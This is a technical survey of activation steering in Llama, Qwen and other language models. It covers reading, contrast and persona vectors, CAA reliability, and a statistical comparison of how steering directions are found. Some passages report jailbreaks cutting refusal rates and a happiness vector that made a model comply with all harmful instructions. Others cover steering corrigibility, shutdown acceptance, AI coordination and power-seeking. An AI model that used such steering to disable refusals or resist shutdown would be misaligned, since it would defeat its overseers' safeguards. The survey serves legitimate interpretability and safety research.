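Projection removes whatever part of the state lies along $v$:

$$h' = h - \frac{h \cdot v}{\|v\|^2}\,v$$

In the earlier example, $h = (2, -1, 0.5)$ and $v = (0.6, 0, 0.8)$ have a dot product of 1.6. At a strength of 2, addition and sign-dependent addition both raise it to 3.6. If the dot product starts at −0.4 instead, addition raises it to 1.6 and sign-dependent addition lowers it to −2.4. Projection turns $h$ into $(1.04, -1, -0.78)$, whose dot product with $v$ is zero. Although $v$ is fixed, the size of the shift under projection and its sign under sign-dependent addition depend on the input.

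The best-controlled evidence for plain addition comes from an experiment on memorized text. LLaMA-2-13B completed 89.3% of a set of famous quotations word for word. Subtracting a reading vector for memorization cut this to 47.6% when the vector was built from quotations and to 37.9% when it was built from the openings of famous books. As a control, vectors with the same numbers in shuffled order left the share above 85%. The model's accuracy on the dates of historical events fell only from 97.2% to 96.2%.

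Addition is less suitable when the right behaviour depends on the request. Zou and colleagues built a reading vector for harmfulness on Vicuna-13B, hoping to make the model refuse dangerous instructions even when the prompt contained a jailbreak, which is text designed to bypass its training. Adding this vector makes every instruction look more harmful, including harmless ones. Sign-dependent addition should exaggerate the difference between harmful and harmless instructions, provided they fall on opposite sides of zero along $v$. They tested both methods on 500 instructions, half of them harmful. The first figure in each cell is the percentage of harmless instructions the model followed, and the second is the percentage of harmful ones it refused.

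| Operation | Plain prompt | Handwritten jailbreak | Automated jailbreak |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 94 / 99 | 98 / 65 | 98 / 16 |
| Addition | 86 / 99 | 95 / 78 | 92 / 81 |
| Sign-dependent addition | 88 / 99 | 96 / 84 | 92 / 83 |

Both operations made the model far more resistant to jailbreaks and somewhat less helpful. The sign-dependent version did at least as well as plain addition on every test, but its only sizable lead was on handwritten jailbreaks, 84% against 78%. On harmless instructions it led by at most two points, or about five instructions out of 250. Letting the sign depend on the input therefore did little to reduce the conflict between refusing harmful requests and following harmless ones.

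### Results on TruthfulQA

Zou and colleagues compared the controllers by repeating the standard MC1 procedure on steered models. They used generic instruction data both to build the reading vectors and to train LoRRA, so that no information from TruthfulQA would leak in. They also tried a version of Activation Addition that uses the difference between the last tokens of two prompts. The table shows the percentage of questions that each of two LLaMA-2-Chat models answered correctly.

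| Controller | 7B | 13B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 31.0 | 35.9 |
| Activation Addition (variant) | 33.7 | 38.8 |
| Reading vector | 34.1 | 42.4 |
| LoRRA | 42.3 | 47.5 |
| Contrast vector | 47.9 | 54.0 |

These results date from October 2023, when the models were only a few months old. The paper claimed the best published MC1 score for the contrast vector and noted that it brought the 13B model close to GPT-4, a comparison now only of historical interest. The ranking of the controllers still matters. On the 7B model, the contrast vector gained 16.9 points, and LoRRA kept about two thirds of that gain without the extra computation. The reading vector gained only 3.1 points and was barely ahead of Activation Addition, which needs no PCA and far less data.

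The contrast vector may have done better than the reading vector partly because of its data, and not only because it adapts to the input. It came from the TruthfulQA questions themselves, while the reading vector came from unrelated instructions, and a fixed vector built from similar questions might have closed part of the gap. Representation Engineering suggests, in its criticism of reading vectors, that steering has to adapt to the input. LoRRA is better evidence for this than the contrast vector, because it too was trained on unrelated instructions and still did much better than the reading vector. But its advantage could also come from training, since adapters can make changes that no added vector can.

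MC1 also cannot measure the loss of informativeness that Li and colleagues found with ITI, because the model only ranks prewritten answers.

### Effects on more than one attribute

In some experiments, steering one attribute unintentionally changed another. Zou and colleagues built reading vectors for six emotions from short scenarios, such as finding a worm in an apple for disgust, and added them to LLaMA-2-Chat-13B. Without steering, the model complied with none of 500 harmful instructions. It complied with all of them when the happiness vector was added, and with none when the sadness vector was added. An operator who used the happiness vector to make a chatbot more cheerful would also have stopped it from refusing harmful instructions. Zou and colleagues compare this with how people in a good mood tend to agree to requests, but a simpler explanation is that the happiness vector overlaps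 with a direction for agreeing.

Such spillover can be useful, as when a vector built only from racial stereotypes also reduced gender bias. When asked to describe a patient with sarcoidosis, an inflammatory disease, the unsteered 13B model described a woman 97% of the time and a black woman 60%. Subtracting the vector lowered these figures to 55% and 13%.

Zou and colleagues deliberately targeted two attributes in only one of their control experiments. They used MACHIAVELLI, a benchmark of text-based games that scores a model's choices for the points they earn, the power they gain and the immorality they involve. Lower scores for power and immorality are better. They trained LoRRA adapters on instructions to play either a "power-seeking and immoral" character or a "power-aversive and moral" one, then averaged the scores over 30 games.

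| Model | Control | Reward | Power | Immorality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 7B | Towards both | 16.8 | 108.0 | 110.0 |
| 7B | None | 19.5 | 106.2 | 100.2 |
| 7B | Away from both | 19.4 | 100.0 | 93.5 |
| 13B | Towards both | 17.6 | 105.5 | 97.6 |
| 13B | None | 17.7 | 105.4 | 96.6 |
| 13B | Away from both | 18.8 | 99.9 | 92.4 |

Steering away from both attributes lowered both scores by about 4 to 7 points on each model, while the reward stayed the same or rose slightly. Steering towards them had a clear effect on immorality in the 7B model but almost no effect on the 13B model.

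The experiment shows that one intervention can move two attributes together, but it is weak evidence about the effect of adding two steering vectors. A single prompt named both attributes, so the adapters learned one combined contrast, and power-seeking and immorality already tend to occur together in these games. Zou and colleagues did not train adapters for either attribute alone, so it is unclear whether targeting both at once weakened the effect on each.

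## Contrastive Activation Addition: averaged differences and how reliably they steer

Contrastive Activation Addition (CAA) computes a steering vector by averaging the differences between paired hidden states, extending Activation Addition from a single contrast pair to several hundred. It uses the same difference of means that ITI applies to attention heads, but adds it to the residual stream at one layer, so there are no heads to select. In *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition*, Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues (2023) tested CAA on the 7B and 13B versions of Llama 2 Chat, which Meta had already trained with human feedback to be helpful and safe. Later papers often cite this work under the first author's former name, Rimsky.

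### A contrast pair that differs in one letter

Each contrast pair is one multiple-choice question with two different answers. One question for corrigibility (a model's willingness to let people correct or change it) is whether the model consents to using more slang and less formal language. Option A is to consent and option B is to decline. The positive text is the question followed by the letter A, and the negative text is the same question followed by B. The model processes both texts, and CAA records the hidden state at the answer letter in a chosen layer. The two texts are identical up to that letter, so they cannot differ in wording or topic before it.

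A single letter can represent the attribute because the attention heads can attend to the option it stands for. Panickssery and colleagues checked this by letting the model continue writing after each letter. The model typically justified the answer, even when it would not normally give that answer.

With $x_i$ for question $i$, $c_i^+$ for the letter of the answer that shows the attribute and $c_i^-$ for the other letter, the steering vector from $N$ questions is

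$$v = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\left[h(x_i, c_i^+) - h(x_i, c_i^-)\right]$$

In the slang example, the difference contains whatever separates consenting from declining, but also whatever separates the letter A from the letter B. Suppose each difference is the sum of a shared shift $\mu$ for the attribute, a letter effect $\lambda$ and a remainder $\varepsilon_i$:

$$d_i = \mu + s_i\lambda + \varepsilon_i$$

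Here $s_i$ is +1 if the matching answer is A and −1 if it is B. If each letter is the matching answer equally often, the letter effects cancel in the average. For example, with $\mu = (2, 0)$ and $\lambda = (0, 3)$, a question whose matching answer is A gives the difference $(2, 3)$, and one whose matching answer is B gives $(2, -3)$. Their average is $(2, 0)$, which equals $\mu$.

The answer letter has a large effect on the hidden states. When Panickssery and colleagues plotted these states along their main directions of variation, the points always separated by letter. They separated by attribute only from about a third of the way through the layers, and for refusal this happened quite suddenly at layer 10 of the 7B model. Such a plot is an easy way to check whether a set of questions is likely to give a useful vector.

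The number of questions ranged from 290 for corrigibility to 1,000 each for sycophancy and hallucination. Most came from Anthropic's existing test sets, but GPT-4 generated those for hallucination and refusal.

### Length, layer and position

Panickssery and colleagues rescaled the raw vectors at each layer to the same length for every attribute, so a strength of 1 is an equally large shift for corrigibility and for sycophancy. They kept the differences in length between layers because hidden states also grow longer from layer to layer.

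To choose a layer, Panickssery and colleagues steered at every layer in turn with strengths of −1 and +1, and measured the effect on held-out questions. In the 7B model, layer 13 and adjacent layers had the largest effect for all the attributes. In the 13B model, it was usually layer 14 or 15. They used the same held-out questions for the final scores, which slightly favours the chosen layer. They also acknowledge that some layers might have done better at a different strength.

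*Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* found that a vector built at layer 13 still worked when added at other layers, and worked even better at some earlier ones. Its effect dropped steeply around layer 17. The paper suggests that the model has already used the relevant information by then, so changing it has little influence on the output.

During generation, CAA adds $\alpha v$ at every position after the user's prompt and leaves the prompt's own hidden states unchanged.

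### Results for seven attributes

Panickssery and colleagues tested each attribute on 50 held-out questions. The multiple-choice score is the average probability the model gives to the answer showing the attribute. In the open-ended test, the model answered without seeing the options, and GPT-4 rated how strongly each answer showed the attribute on a scale from 0 to 10. Each cell below gives the scores at strengths −1, 0 and +1, with the vector added at layer 13.

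| Attribute | 13B, multiple choice | 7B, multiple choice | 7B, open-ended |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 0.20 / 0.22 / 0.39 | 0.15 / 0.30 / 0.75 | 0.58 / 0.26 / 0.94 |
| Corrigibility | 0.45 / 0.57 / 0.83 | 0.20 / 0.64 / 0.91 | 2.30 / 2.82 / 4.70 |
| Hallucination | 0.42 / 0.54 / 0.78 | 0.39 / 0.81 / 0.90 | 2.60 / 3.28 / 3.84 |
| Preference for short-term reward | 0.44 / 0.49 / 0.66 | 0.40 / 0.75 / 0.73 | 0.20 / 1.65 / 4.38 |
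| "Survival instinct" | 0.28 / 0.35 / 0.63 | 0.27 / 0.34 / 0.62 | 4.28 / 4.75 / 5.66 |
| Sycophancy | 0.56 / 0.63 / 0.60 | 0.54 / 0.69 / 0.62 | 0.26 / 0.58 / 1.26 |
| Refusal | 0.56 / 0.78 / 0.86 | 0.42 / 0.74 / 0.89 | 4.60 / 4.62 / 4.62 |

Corrigibility moved as intended in all three tests, but sycophancy did not. On the 13B model, subtracting the sycophancy vector lowered the multiple-choice score from 0.63 to 0.56, but adding it also lowered the score, to 0.60. The paper describes CAA as steering all seven attributes consistently. This is true of the multiple-choice scores when adding the vector (+1) is compared with subtracting it (−1), but not when each is compared with the unsteered model. A drop of 0.03 on 50 questions could be noise, although the 7B model shows the same pattern with a larger drop.

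The multiple-choice and open-ended tests also give conflicting results. On the 7B model, adding the sycophancy vector made open-ended answers more sycophantic but lowered the multiple-choice score. The refusal vector clearly changed the multiple-choice score but left the open-ended score almost unchanged. For coordination with other AIs, both adding and subtracting the vector raised the open-ended score. A vector's success on multiple-choice questions is therefore only weak evidence that it will work on ordinary text.

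The name "survival instinct" is misleading, because the scores seem to measure its opposite. GPT-4 was instructed to give the highest rating to answers that accepted being switched off. In the published example, the model agreed to its own shutdown when the vector was added and objected when it was subtracted.

CAA also compares reasonably well with prompting. On multiple-choice questions with the 13B model, the vector alone scored higher than a system prompt asking for the attribute for four of the seven attributes, and lower for three. Using both gave the highest score for five attributes. For sycophancy and refusal, using both scored slightly worse than the prompt alone.

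Fine-tuning the 7B model on the same questions gave a higher open-ended score than CAA for five of the seven attributes. Fine-tuning took ten minutes on two GPUs, while building a CAA vector took less than five minutes on one. The fine-tuned model had apparently not learned sycophancy, since it chose the sycophantic answer on only 44% of the held-out multiple-choice questions. The paper instead presents sycophancy as a case where fine-tuning failed to carry over from multiple-choice questions to free text.

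### Effects on knowledge and text quality

Panickssery and colleagues tested whether steering damages general knowledge, using 570 MMLU exam questions cut down to two options each. The unsteered 13B model gave the correct answer an average probability of 0.63. With the various vectors at strengths of −1 and +1, the average ranged from 0.57 to 0.65, and they conclude that steering has no significant effect.

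Guessing would score 0.50, so the fall from 0.63 to 0.57 at the lower end of that range removes nearly half of the model's lead over chance. It occurred when the hallucination vector was subtracted, which is perhaps where one would least expect it. However, the score is an average probability, so it can fall because the model is less confident, even if it still prefers the right answers. On TruthfulQA, subtracting the sycophancy vector raised the 13B model's score from 0.60 to 0.62, and adding it lowered the score to 0.57. These effects are small but in the expected direction.

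"Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition" uses a narrow range of strengths, with published examples at −2 and +2, because GPT-4 and human readers both judged that larger strengths made the text worse. The paper suggests that this limit may come from adding the vector at every generated position, and that steering fewer, better-chosen tokens would allow a stronger effect for the same loss of quality.

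### Inputs that move the wrong way

An average score can rise even if the vector has the opposite effect on many individual inputs. Tan, Chanin and colleagues (2024), in *Analysing the Generalisation and Reliability of Steering Vectors*, therefore measured the effect question by question. They built CAA vectors from 40 sets of multiple-choice questions, for the 7B Llama 2 Chat model and a 14B Qwen model. For each question they took the difference between the model's raw scores, or logits, for the two answers:

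$$m = \text{logit}(y^+) - \text{logit}(y^-)$$

where $y^+$ is the answer that shows the attribute. They computed $m$ at seven strengths from −1.5 to 1.5 and fitted a straight line. The slope of that line is what they call steerability. A negative slope means that adding the vector makes the model less likely to show the attribute.

Steerability varied widely within every dataset, and on several datasets almost half of the questions had a negative slope. Where the typical slope was low, the questions often fell into two clusters, sometimes with one below zero. Searching again for the best layer on the worst datasets gave the same layer, so a poor choice of layer does not explain the failures.

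The answer letter is part of the explanation. Tan and colleagues balanced their data so that A and B (and "Yes" and "No", where those were the options) matched the attribute equally often, but many vectors still worked much better when the matching answer was one particular letter. That letter was B for one corrigibility dataset and A for a dataset about the model's awareness of being an AI. Vectors also tended to work better when the matching answer was "Yes".

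Suppose adding a vector raises the matching answer's lead by 1 on average, but also favours A over B by 1.5. Questions whose matching answer is A then gain 2.5, and questions whose matching answer is B lose 0.5. The average gain is still 1, although half the questions moved the wrong way. Such a bias could produce the two clusters. Balancing the data cancels the letter effect in the average difference, but the later layers may still respond to the vector differently for the two letters. On many datasets, much of the variation remained unexplained even after Tan and colleagues accounted for letters and for "Yes" and "No".

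They also changed the prompt between building a vector and using it, for example by adding an instruction to show or avoid the attribute. Vectors that worked well under the original prompt mostly kept working, with rank correlations of 0.89 for Llama and 0.69 for Qwen. Transfer was somewhat better when the unsteered model behaved similarly under the two prompts, though the correlations were weak, at −0.26 and −0.46. If this pattern is general, it is inconvenient, because people often want to steer a model towards something it does not normally do.

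Attributes that were easy to steer in Llama were usually easy to steer in Qwen as well, with a rank correlation of 0.77. Tan and colleagues conclude that steerability depends mostly on the dataset and much less on the model.

### What predicts failure

Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, looked for properties of a dataset that predict whether its steering vector will work. They used 36 of these multiple-choice datasets and the 7B Llama 2 Chat model. At a strength of 1, the vectors moved the model away from the intended answer on about a third of all questions, and the share ranged from 3% to 50% between datasets.

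How well the individual differences agree with each other helps predict how reliably the vector steers. Agreement was measured by the cosine between each contrast pair's difference $d_i$ and the steering vector $v$, which is 1 if the two point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. Where the cosines were high, steering had a larger effect and fewer questions moved the wrong way. In the least steerable datasets, many differences were close to right angles with $v$.

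The other predictor is how clearly the positive and negative hidden states separate along $v$. Braun and colleagues measured this with the discriminability index

$$d' = \frac{|\mu_+ - \mu_-|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}(\sigma_+^2 + \sigma_-^2)}}$$

where $\mu_+$ and $\mu_-$ are the average positions of the two groups along $v$, and $\sigma_+$ and $\sigma_-$ are their standard deviations. If the averages are 2 apart and both standard deviations are 0.5, $d'$ is 4 and the groups hardly overlap. With standard deviations of 2, $d'$ is 1 and they overlap heavily. Both predictors need only the hidden states from which the vector comes, so an operator can compute them before steering anything.

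Collecting more contrast pairs does not make steering reliable. Vectors computed from different random samples of 200 to 500 examples had cosine similarities above 0.99 with each other, so the average was already stable. Yet on some datasets, adding the averaged vector still shifted the model in the wrong direction on half of the questions.

Changing the format of the pairs did not help much either. Braun and colleagues compared seven formats, which differed in whether the text contained an answer letter, an instruction or five worked examples. All seven had a positive effect on average, none was clearly best, and between 29% and 43% of questions moved the wrong way. Vectors for the same dataset had cosine similarities between 0.07 and 0.86, so vectors nearly at right angles can steer about equally well. This makes it hard to call any one of them the model's direction for the attribute.

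*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (Braun, 2026), a longer version of this work, argues that CAA fails when the model represents the attribute in a non-linear way that no single vector can approximate. The evidence fits this view but doesn't establish it, because questions that mix several attributes or test the attribute badly would also produce differences that point in different directions. Braun and colleagues mention the data as a possible cause. All seven formats failed on similar datasets, but this doesn't rule out the data as the cause, because the formats shared the same underlying questions. All of these results come from multiple-choice tests on a single model released in 2023.

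### Larger models

CAA seems to have less effect on larger models. Ali, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms*, applied it to the 7B, 13B and 70B versions of Llama 2 Chat, using multiple-choice questions about refusal. They summarize the largest effect $y$ on a model with $x$ billion parameters as

$$y = 0.081 + 2.4\,e^{-0.42x}$$

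which gives about 0.21 for 7B, 0.09 for 13B and 0.08 for 70B. The curve has three adjustable numbers and they fitted it to three models, so it would have matched almost any decline. It says little about other sizes.

The decline has some independent support. In the results of Panickssery and colleagues, the gap between the multiple-choice scores at −1 and +1 was larger on the 7B model than on the 13B model for six of the seven attributes and equal for the other. For corrigibility, the gap was 0.71 on the 7B model and 0.38 on the 13B model. Layer 13 was not quite the best layer for the 13B model, which may account for some of the difference. Ali and colleagues suggest that the additional layers of a larger model weaken the vector's effect. The same strength may also produce a smaller change relative to the larger model's hidden states, in which case a higher strength might restore the effect.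 In all three models, the best layer was about 40% of the way through.

### How much of the attribute is already there

CAA adds the same shift whether or not the hidden state already shows the attribute. Marshall, Scherlis and Belrose (2024), in *Refusal in LLMs is an Affine Function*, regard this as one of its main limitations and propose a correction. Let $\mu^+$ and $\mu^-$ be the average hidden states with and without the attribute, so that $v = \mu^+ - \mu^-$. The amount of the attribute already present in a state $h$ is then

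$$a(h) = \frac{(h - \mu^-)\cdot v}{\|v\|^2}$$

This is 0 for the average example without the attribute and 1 for the average example with it. It is an affine function of $h$, which means a linear function plus a constant. The two methods differ in one term:

$$\text{CAA:}\quad h' = h + \alpha v$$

$$\text{Affine version:}\quad h' = h + (\alpha - a(h))\,v$$

Suppose hidden states average 1 along $v$ without the attribute and 3 with it, and two states start at 1.4 and 2.8. With $\alpha = 1$, CAA moves each up by 2, to 3.4 and 4.8. The affine version moves both to 3, because it uses $\alpha$ to set where a state ends up along $v$ rather than how far it moves.

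The affine version also removes attributes differently. The projection Zou and colleagues used in RepE moves the state to zero along $v$, which is correct only if zero means the attribute is absent. Marshall and colleagues point out that typical hidden states often lie far from zero. Their formula with $\alpha = 0$ instead moves the state to the average of the examples without the attribute.

Marshall and colleagues accept that a constant shift may be preferable to a fixed end point when an operator only wants to make an attribute somewhat more likely and still let the prompt influence how much of it appears. Their correction uses the same direction as CAA, so it offers no obvious fix when that direction matches the attribute poorly. Braun and colleagues were unsure whether their findings would apply to methods of this kind.

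### Persona vectors

Differences of means are still widely used, but newer methods have mostly dropped the answer letter. In 2025, Chen, Arditi and colleagues introduced persona vectors, which need only a plain-language description of a character trait. As Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues describe in *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (2026), the operator writes some instructions that call for the trait and others that call for its opposite. For a planning trait, *Do LLMs Experience an Internal Polylogue?* (2026) uses "Respond like a strategic planner" and "Do not plan or outline". The model answers the same questions under both kinds of instruction, for example 20 questions with five wordings of each instruction. Another language model scores every answer for the trait and for coherence, and the operator discards those that fail either test. The persona vector is the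 average hidden state over all tokens of the remaining positive answers, minus the same average for the negative ones.

This avoids the answer-letter problem, because the hidden states come from the kind of text the model will later write. But the two sets of answers no longer use the same words, so differences in length or tone can get into the vector again.

Operators can subtract a persona vector to suppress a trait, measure how far hidden states lie along it to monitor whether a model's character is changing, or use it to filter training data. *VSPO* (2026) instead applies steering during reinforcement learning, aiming to make the change permanent.

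To study when such vectors form, Moskvoretskii and colleagues extracted vectors for four traits from 17 stages in the training of OLMo-3-7B, whose developers published its intermediate versions. Usable vectors appeared within the first 0.22% of pretraining, the long phase in which a model learns to predict text. These early vectors had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 with the final ones, but they still steered the finished chat model. The traits developed at different speeds, and humour had barely emerged by the end.

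To compare strengths across stages, they also changed the steering formula:

$$h' = h + c\,m\,\frac{v}{\|v\|}$$

where $m$ is the average length of the hidden states at that layer. The strength $c$ is then a fraction of the hidden state's typical length, which would also allow a fairer comparison between models of different sizes.

The largest survey of persona vectors so far suggests that some traits are hard to strengthen because the model already shows them. In *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026) built vectors for 53 traits in Qwen3-8B and gpt-oss-20b, and had a language model score the answers from 0 to 100. They call a trait natural if the unsteered model scores at least 70 and steering adds no more than 10 points. A trait is steerable if the model starts below 70 and gains at least 10 points, and intractable if it starts low and stays low. In Qwen3-8B,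 24 traits were natural, 28 were steerable and one was intractable. In gpt-oss-20b, 29 were natural, 18 were steerable and five were intractable, and the model refused to write the positive examples for the remaining trait. All nine traits related to carrying out tasks, such as being resourceful, were natural in both models.

These results are hard to reconcile with Tan and colleagues' conclusion that steerability depends mostly on the dataset. Zeng and colleagues could steer 16 of 19 general traits, such as optimism and sarcasm, in Qwen3-8B but only 7 in gpt-oss-20b. The two studies measure different things, though, since Tan and colleagues compared rankings while Zeng and colleagues counted traits that passed a threshold. Part of the gap between the models arises because gpt-oss-20b showed more of the traits before steering. Gpt-oss-20b graded all the answers, including its own, and Zeng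 and colleagues checked its grades against another model's on only three traits. They also averaged over prompts, so their map doesn't show how often steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

In addition to ratings by a language model, *Persona Vectors in Games* (2026) records the steered model's decisions, such as how much money it shares with another player. The gap between reading and steering seen with ITI and RepE seems to persist for personality. *Activation Steering with Jungian Cognitive Functions* (2026) cites a study of the Big Five personality traits in which linear directions worked well as probes but less well as steering vectors.

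Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026), in *The Assistant Axis*, applied the difference of means to a chat model's whole default character. They had three models with between 27 and 70 billion parameters play 275 roles, from consultant to ghost, and averaged the hidden states for each role. They then subtracted the average over the roles from the average hidden state of the model answering as its usual self, and called the resulting direction the Assistant Axis. Steering away from the usual self made the models more willing to take on other identities, and at extreme strengths their style often became mystical and theatrical. To keep a model in its default character, Lu and colleagues limited how far its hidden states could move along the axis, leaving states within the normal range unchanged, instead of adding a constant vector. The correction therefore depends on where the state already is,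 as in the affine version of CAA.

Lu and colleagues also compared their axis with the first principal component of the role vectors. The cosine similarity between the two was above 0.71 in the middle layer of every model, and they worked equally well for steering. Lu and colleagues still recommend the difference of means for other models, because the first principal component may not capture the same contrast there.

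## How the three ways of finding a direction differ

Difference of means, logistic regression and principal component analysis (PCA) can give nearly identical or very different directions on the same hidden states, depending on how much the states vary for reasons unrelated to the attribute, and in which directions. A simple statistical model describes this dependence exactly, and several experiments have compared the directions the three methods give on real language models.

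### Three formulas for the same data

Suppose the hidden states with the attribute follow a normal distribution with mean $\mu_+$, and those without it follow one with mean $\mu_-$. Both distributions have the same covariance matrix $\Sigma$, which describes how much each number in a state varies and which numbers vary together. Let $\delta = \mu_+ - \mu_-$. With enough examples, the difference between the sample means approaches $\delta$.

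Logistic regression estimates the odds that a state has the attribute. If both kinds of state are equally common, the logarithm of these odds is

$$\log\frac{p(+\mid h)}{p(-\mid h)} = \delta^\top \Sigma^{-1} h + \text{constant}$$

The terms quadratic in $h$ cancel because both distributions have the same covariance. Logistic regression fits a function of this form, so its weights approach $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Compared with $\delta$, this vector gives more weight to directions in which the states vary little, because a shift of a given size is easier to detect there.

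For PCA, pair each state that has the attribute with a random one that lacks it, and subtract. The differences have mean $\delta$ and covariance $2\Sigma$, because the two states vary independently. With RepE's alternating signs, the covariance becomes

$$2\Sigma + \delta\delta^\top$$

The first principal component is the leading eigenvector of this matrix. It lies between $\delta$ and the direction in which the states vary most.

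In this example, $\delta = (2, 1)$ and the states have a standard deviation of 2 along the first axis and 0.5 along the second, so $\Sigma = \mathrm{diag}(4, 0.25)$. The last column below gives the share of states that each direction classifies correctly with its best threshold.

| Method | Formula | Direction of length one | Cosine with $\delta$ | Correct |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | $\delta$ | (0.89, 0.45) | 1 | 73% |
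| Logistic regression | $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ | (0.12, 0.99) | 0.55 | 87% |
| PCA | leading eigenvector of $2\Sigma + \delta\delta^\top$ | (0.98, 0.18) | 0.96 | 71% |

The attribute causes the larger shift along the first axis, but logistic regression gives that axis almost no weight because the states vary so much along it. PCA gives it a large weight for the same reason. The cosine between these two directions is only 0.30, so they are about 72 degrees apart.

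If the states varied equally in every direction, all three methods would give $\delta$. When the states vary much more in some directions than in others, PCA can miss the attribute entirely. With $\delta = (0, 1)$ and the same $\Sigma$, PCA's matrix has 8 and 1.5 on the diagonal, so the first component is $(1, 0)$, at right angles to $\delta$. The other two methods still give $(0, 1)$.

RepE often pairs examples at random without knowing which of them show the attribute. Half of these pairs then contain two states of the same kind, and the covariance of the differences becomes $2\Sigma + \tfrac{1}{2}\delta\delta^\top$. This is exactly twice the covariance of the unpaired states, so random pairing gives the same direction as running PCA on the states themselves. In the example, that direction is $(0.99, 0.11)$, slightly further from $\delta$ than before. (RepE also rescales each difference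 to the same length, which these formulas leave out.)

### What matched pairs change

Random pairs make PCA look worse than it has to be. When two inputs share the same question or the same response text, their hidden states also share much of their variation, and subtraction removes the shared part. If the correlation between the two states is $\rho$, the matrix becomes

$$2(1-\rho)\Sigma + \delta\delta^\top$$

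At $\rho = 0.9$, the first component in the example is $(0.92, 0.40)$ and its cosine with $\delta$ is above 0.99. As $\rho$ approaches 1, the component approaches $\delta$. RepE's pairs for functions, where the same response follows opposite instructions, are therefore much better suited to PCA than its random pairs for concepts.

The difference of means doesn't depend on pairing in this way, because the average of the paired differences equals the difference of the two averages however one forms the pairs. Matching still helps when there are few examples. The random error in the average of $N$ differences has covariance $2(1-\rho)\Sigma/N$, so matched pairs with $\rho = 0.9$ give the same precision as ten times as many unmatched pairs with $\rho = 0$.

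### Why a good classifier can steer badly

In the example, logistic regression classifies best but gives the direction furthest from $\delta$. A shift of $(0.15, 1.23)$ along it raises the classifier's score as much as the full shift of $(2, 1)$, but hardly moves the state along the first axis. If the later layers rely on that axis to produce the attribute, the output will barely change. Making the shift longer doesn't solve this, because a shift as long as $\delta$ along the regression direction moves the state more than four standard deviations along the second axis, which may be enough to damage the text.

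Classifier weights can also involve features unrelated to the attribute. Suppose a state has two numbers and the attribute changes only the first, so $\delta = (1, 0)$, but both numbers have variance 1 and a correlation of 0.9. Then $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$ points along $(1, -0.9)$. The classifier subtracts the second number to cancel noise that the two numbers share, but steering along this direction would lower the second number. If that number stood for politeness, a vector meant to change only truthfulness would also change politeness.

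In practice, a probe's weights may differ noticeably from $\Sigma^{-1}\delta$. Im and Li point out that the first step of gradient descent from zero weights gives a direction close to the difference of means. With zero weights, the probe assigns every state a probability of one half, so if there are equal numbers of examples of each kind, the step is proportional to $\delta/4$. Further training can move the weights away from $\delta$, especially when there are few examples. A few hundred examples also cannot determine $\Sigma$ for hidden states of several thousand numbers, so many different probes can fit the training data perfectly. But a shortage of examples can't explain every case where a probe steers badly. In ITI, the difference of means steered better than the probe weights, even though the heads' outputs had only 128 numbers and the probes had thousands of examples.

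Zou and colleagues tested how classifying with a direction differs from steering with it, using a concept they call utility, roughly how pleasant a situation is. They recorded hidden states of LLaMA-2-Chat-13B on short scenarios and found a direction in five ways: the difference of means, logistic regression, PCA, the difference between the centres of two automatically found clusters, and the hidden state for "Love" minus that for "Hate".

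Each direction went through three tests. The first measured how well it classified unseen scenarios. In the second, the model continued 250 half-finished scenarios, once with the vector added and once with it subtracted, and a sentiment classifier checked whether adding the vector gave the more positive continuation. The third removed the direction from the hidden states by projection and measured how far classification accuracy fell.

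Logistic regression classified best but hardly steered the model. The Love–Hate vector classified and steered well, but removing it caused no noticeable loss of accuracy, so the model's states must also contain the same information in other directions. PCA and clustering did well on all three tests, and the difference of means did best overall.

This is good evidence that accurate classification does not guarantee an effect on the output, but weaker evidence for a general ranking of the methods, because it covers only one concept in one model and positive sentiment is only a rough substitute for utility. The data also suited PCA unusually well. Zou and colleagues applied PCA to the states themselves, and the first component accounted for far more of the variance than any other, apparently because the scenarios differed mainly in utility.

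### Is the difference of means optimal?

Im and Li prove that the difference of means is the best constant shift by one measure, the average squared distance between a shifted state without the attribute and its partner with it:

$$L(v) = E\,\|h_+ - h_- - v\|^2$$

Write $d = h_+ - h_-$ for the difference within a pair. Since $d$ has mean $\delta$, the loss splits into two parts:

$$L(v) = E\,\|d - \delta\|^2 + \|\delta - v\|^2$$

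The first part does not depend on $v$, and the second is zero when $v = \delta$. With random pairs in the earlier example, the loss is 13.5 without steering and 8.5 after adding $\delta$. The best multiple of the PCA direction reduces it to 8.9, and the best multiple of the regression direction reduces it only to 12.0.

The result holds for almost any data, not only Gaussian data. But it is about distances between hidden states, with every direction weighted equally. The later layers of a model may be much more sensitive to changes in some directions than in others, so the shift that brings the states closest together is not necessarily the one that changes the text most.

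Im and Li also compared the methods on a 7B Llama chat model, using seven behaviours, four of which Panickssery and colleagues had tested with CAA. They added every vector at layer 13 and used separate validation questions to choose its strength from six values between 0.5 and 3. Each cell in the table gives the results for the difference of means, PCA and the classifier, in that order. The multiple-choice score is the average probability, in percent, of the answer that shows the behaviour. The open-ended score is the difference between GPT-4's ratings, on a scale from 1 to 10, with the vector added and with it subtracted. The last column gives the change in the probability of the intended answer, using only the multiple-choice questions where the unsteered model already preferred that answer.

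| Behaviour | Multiple choice | Open-ended | Already preferred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coordination with other AIs | 68.9 / 46.7 / 41.7 | 0.22 / 0.04 / −0.10 | −9.1 / −12.6 / +8.8 |
| Corrigibility | 85.7 / 64.3 / 79.5 | 2.28 / −0.16 / 7.58 | −44.4 / −1.3 / +10.7 |
| One-boxing (a choice in a decision puzzle) | 65.1 / 50.8 / 54.0 | 2.66 / −0.46 / 0.09 | −6.6 / +1.6 / +12.4 |
| Refusal | 87.5 / 64.5 / 79.2 | 0.40 / −0.04 / 0.00 | −33.5 / −7.6 / +2.6 |
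| Self-awareness | 64.9 / 36.2 / 40.3 | 0.76 / 0.00 / 0.00 | −20.8 / −19.4 / +1.4 |
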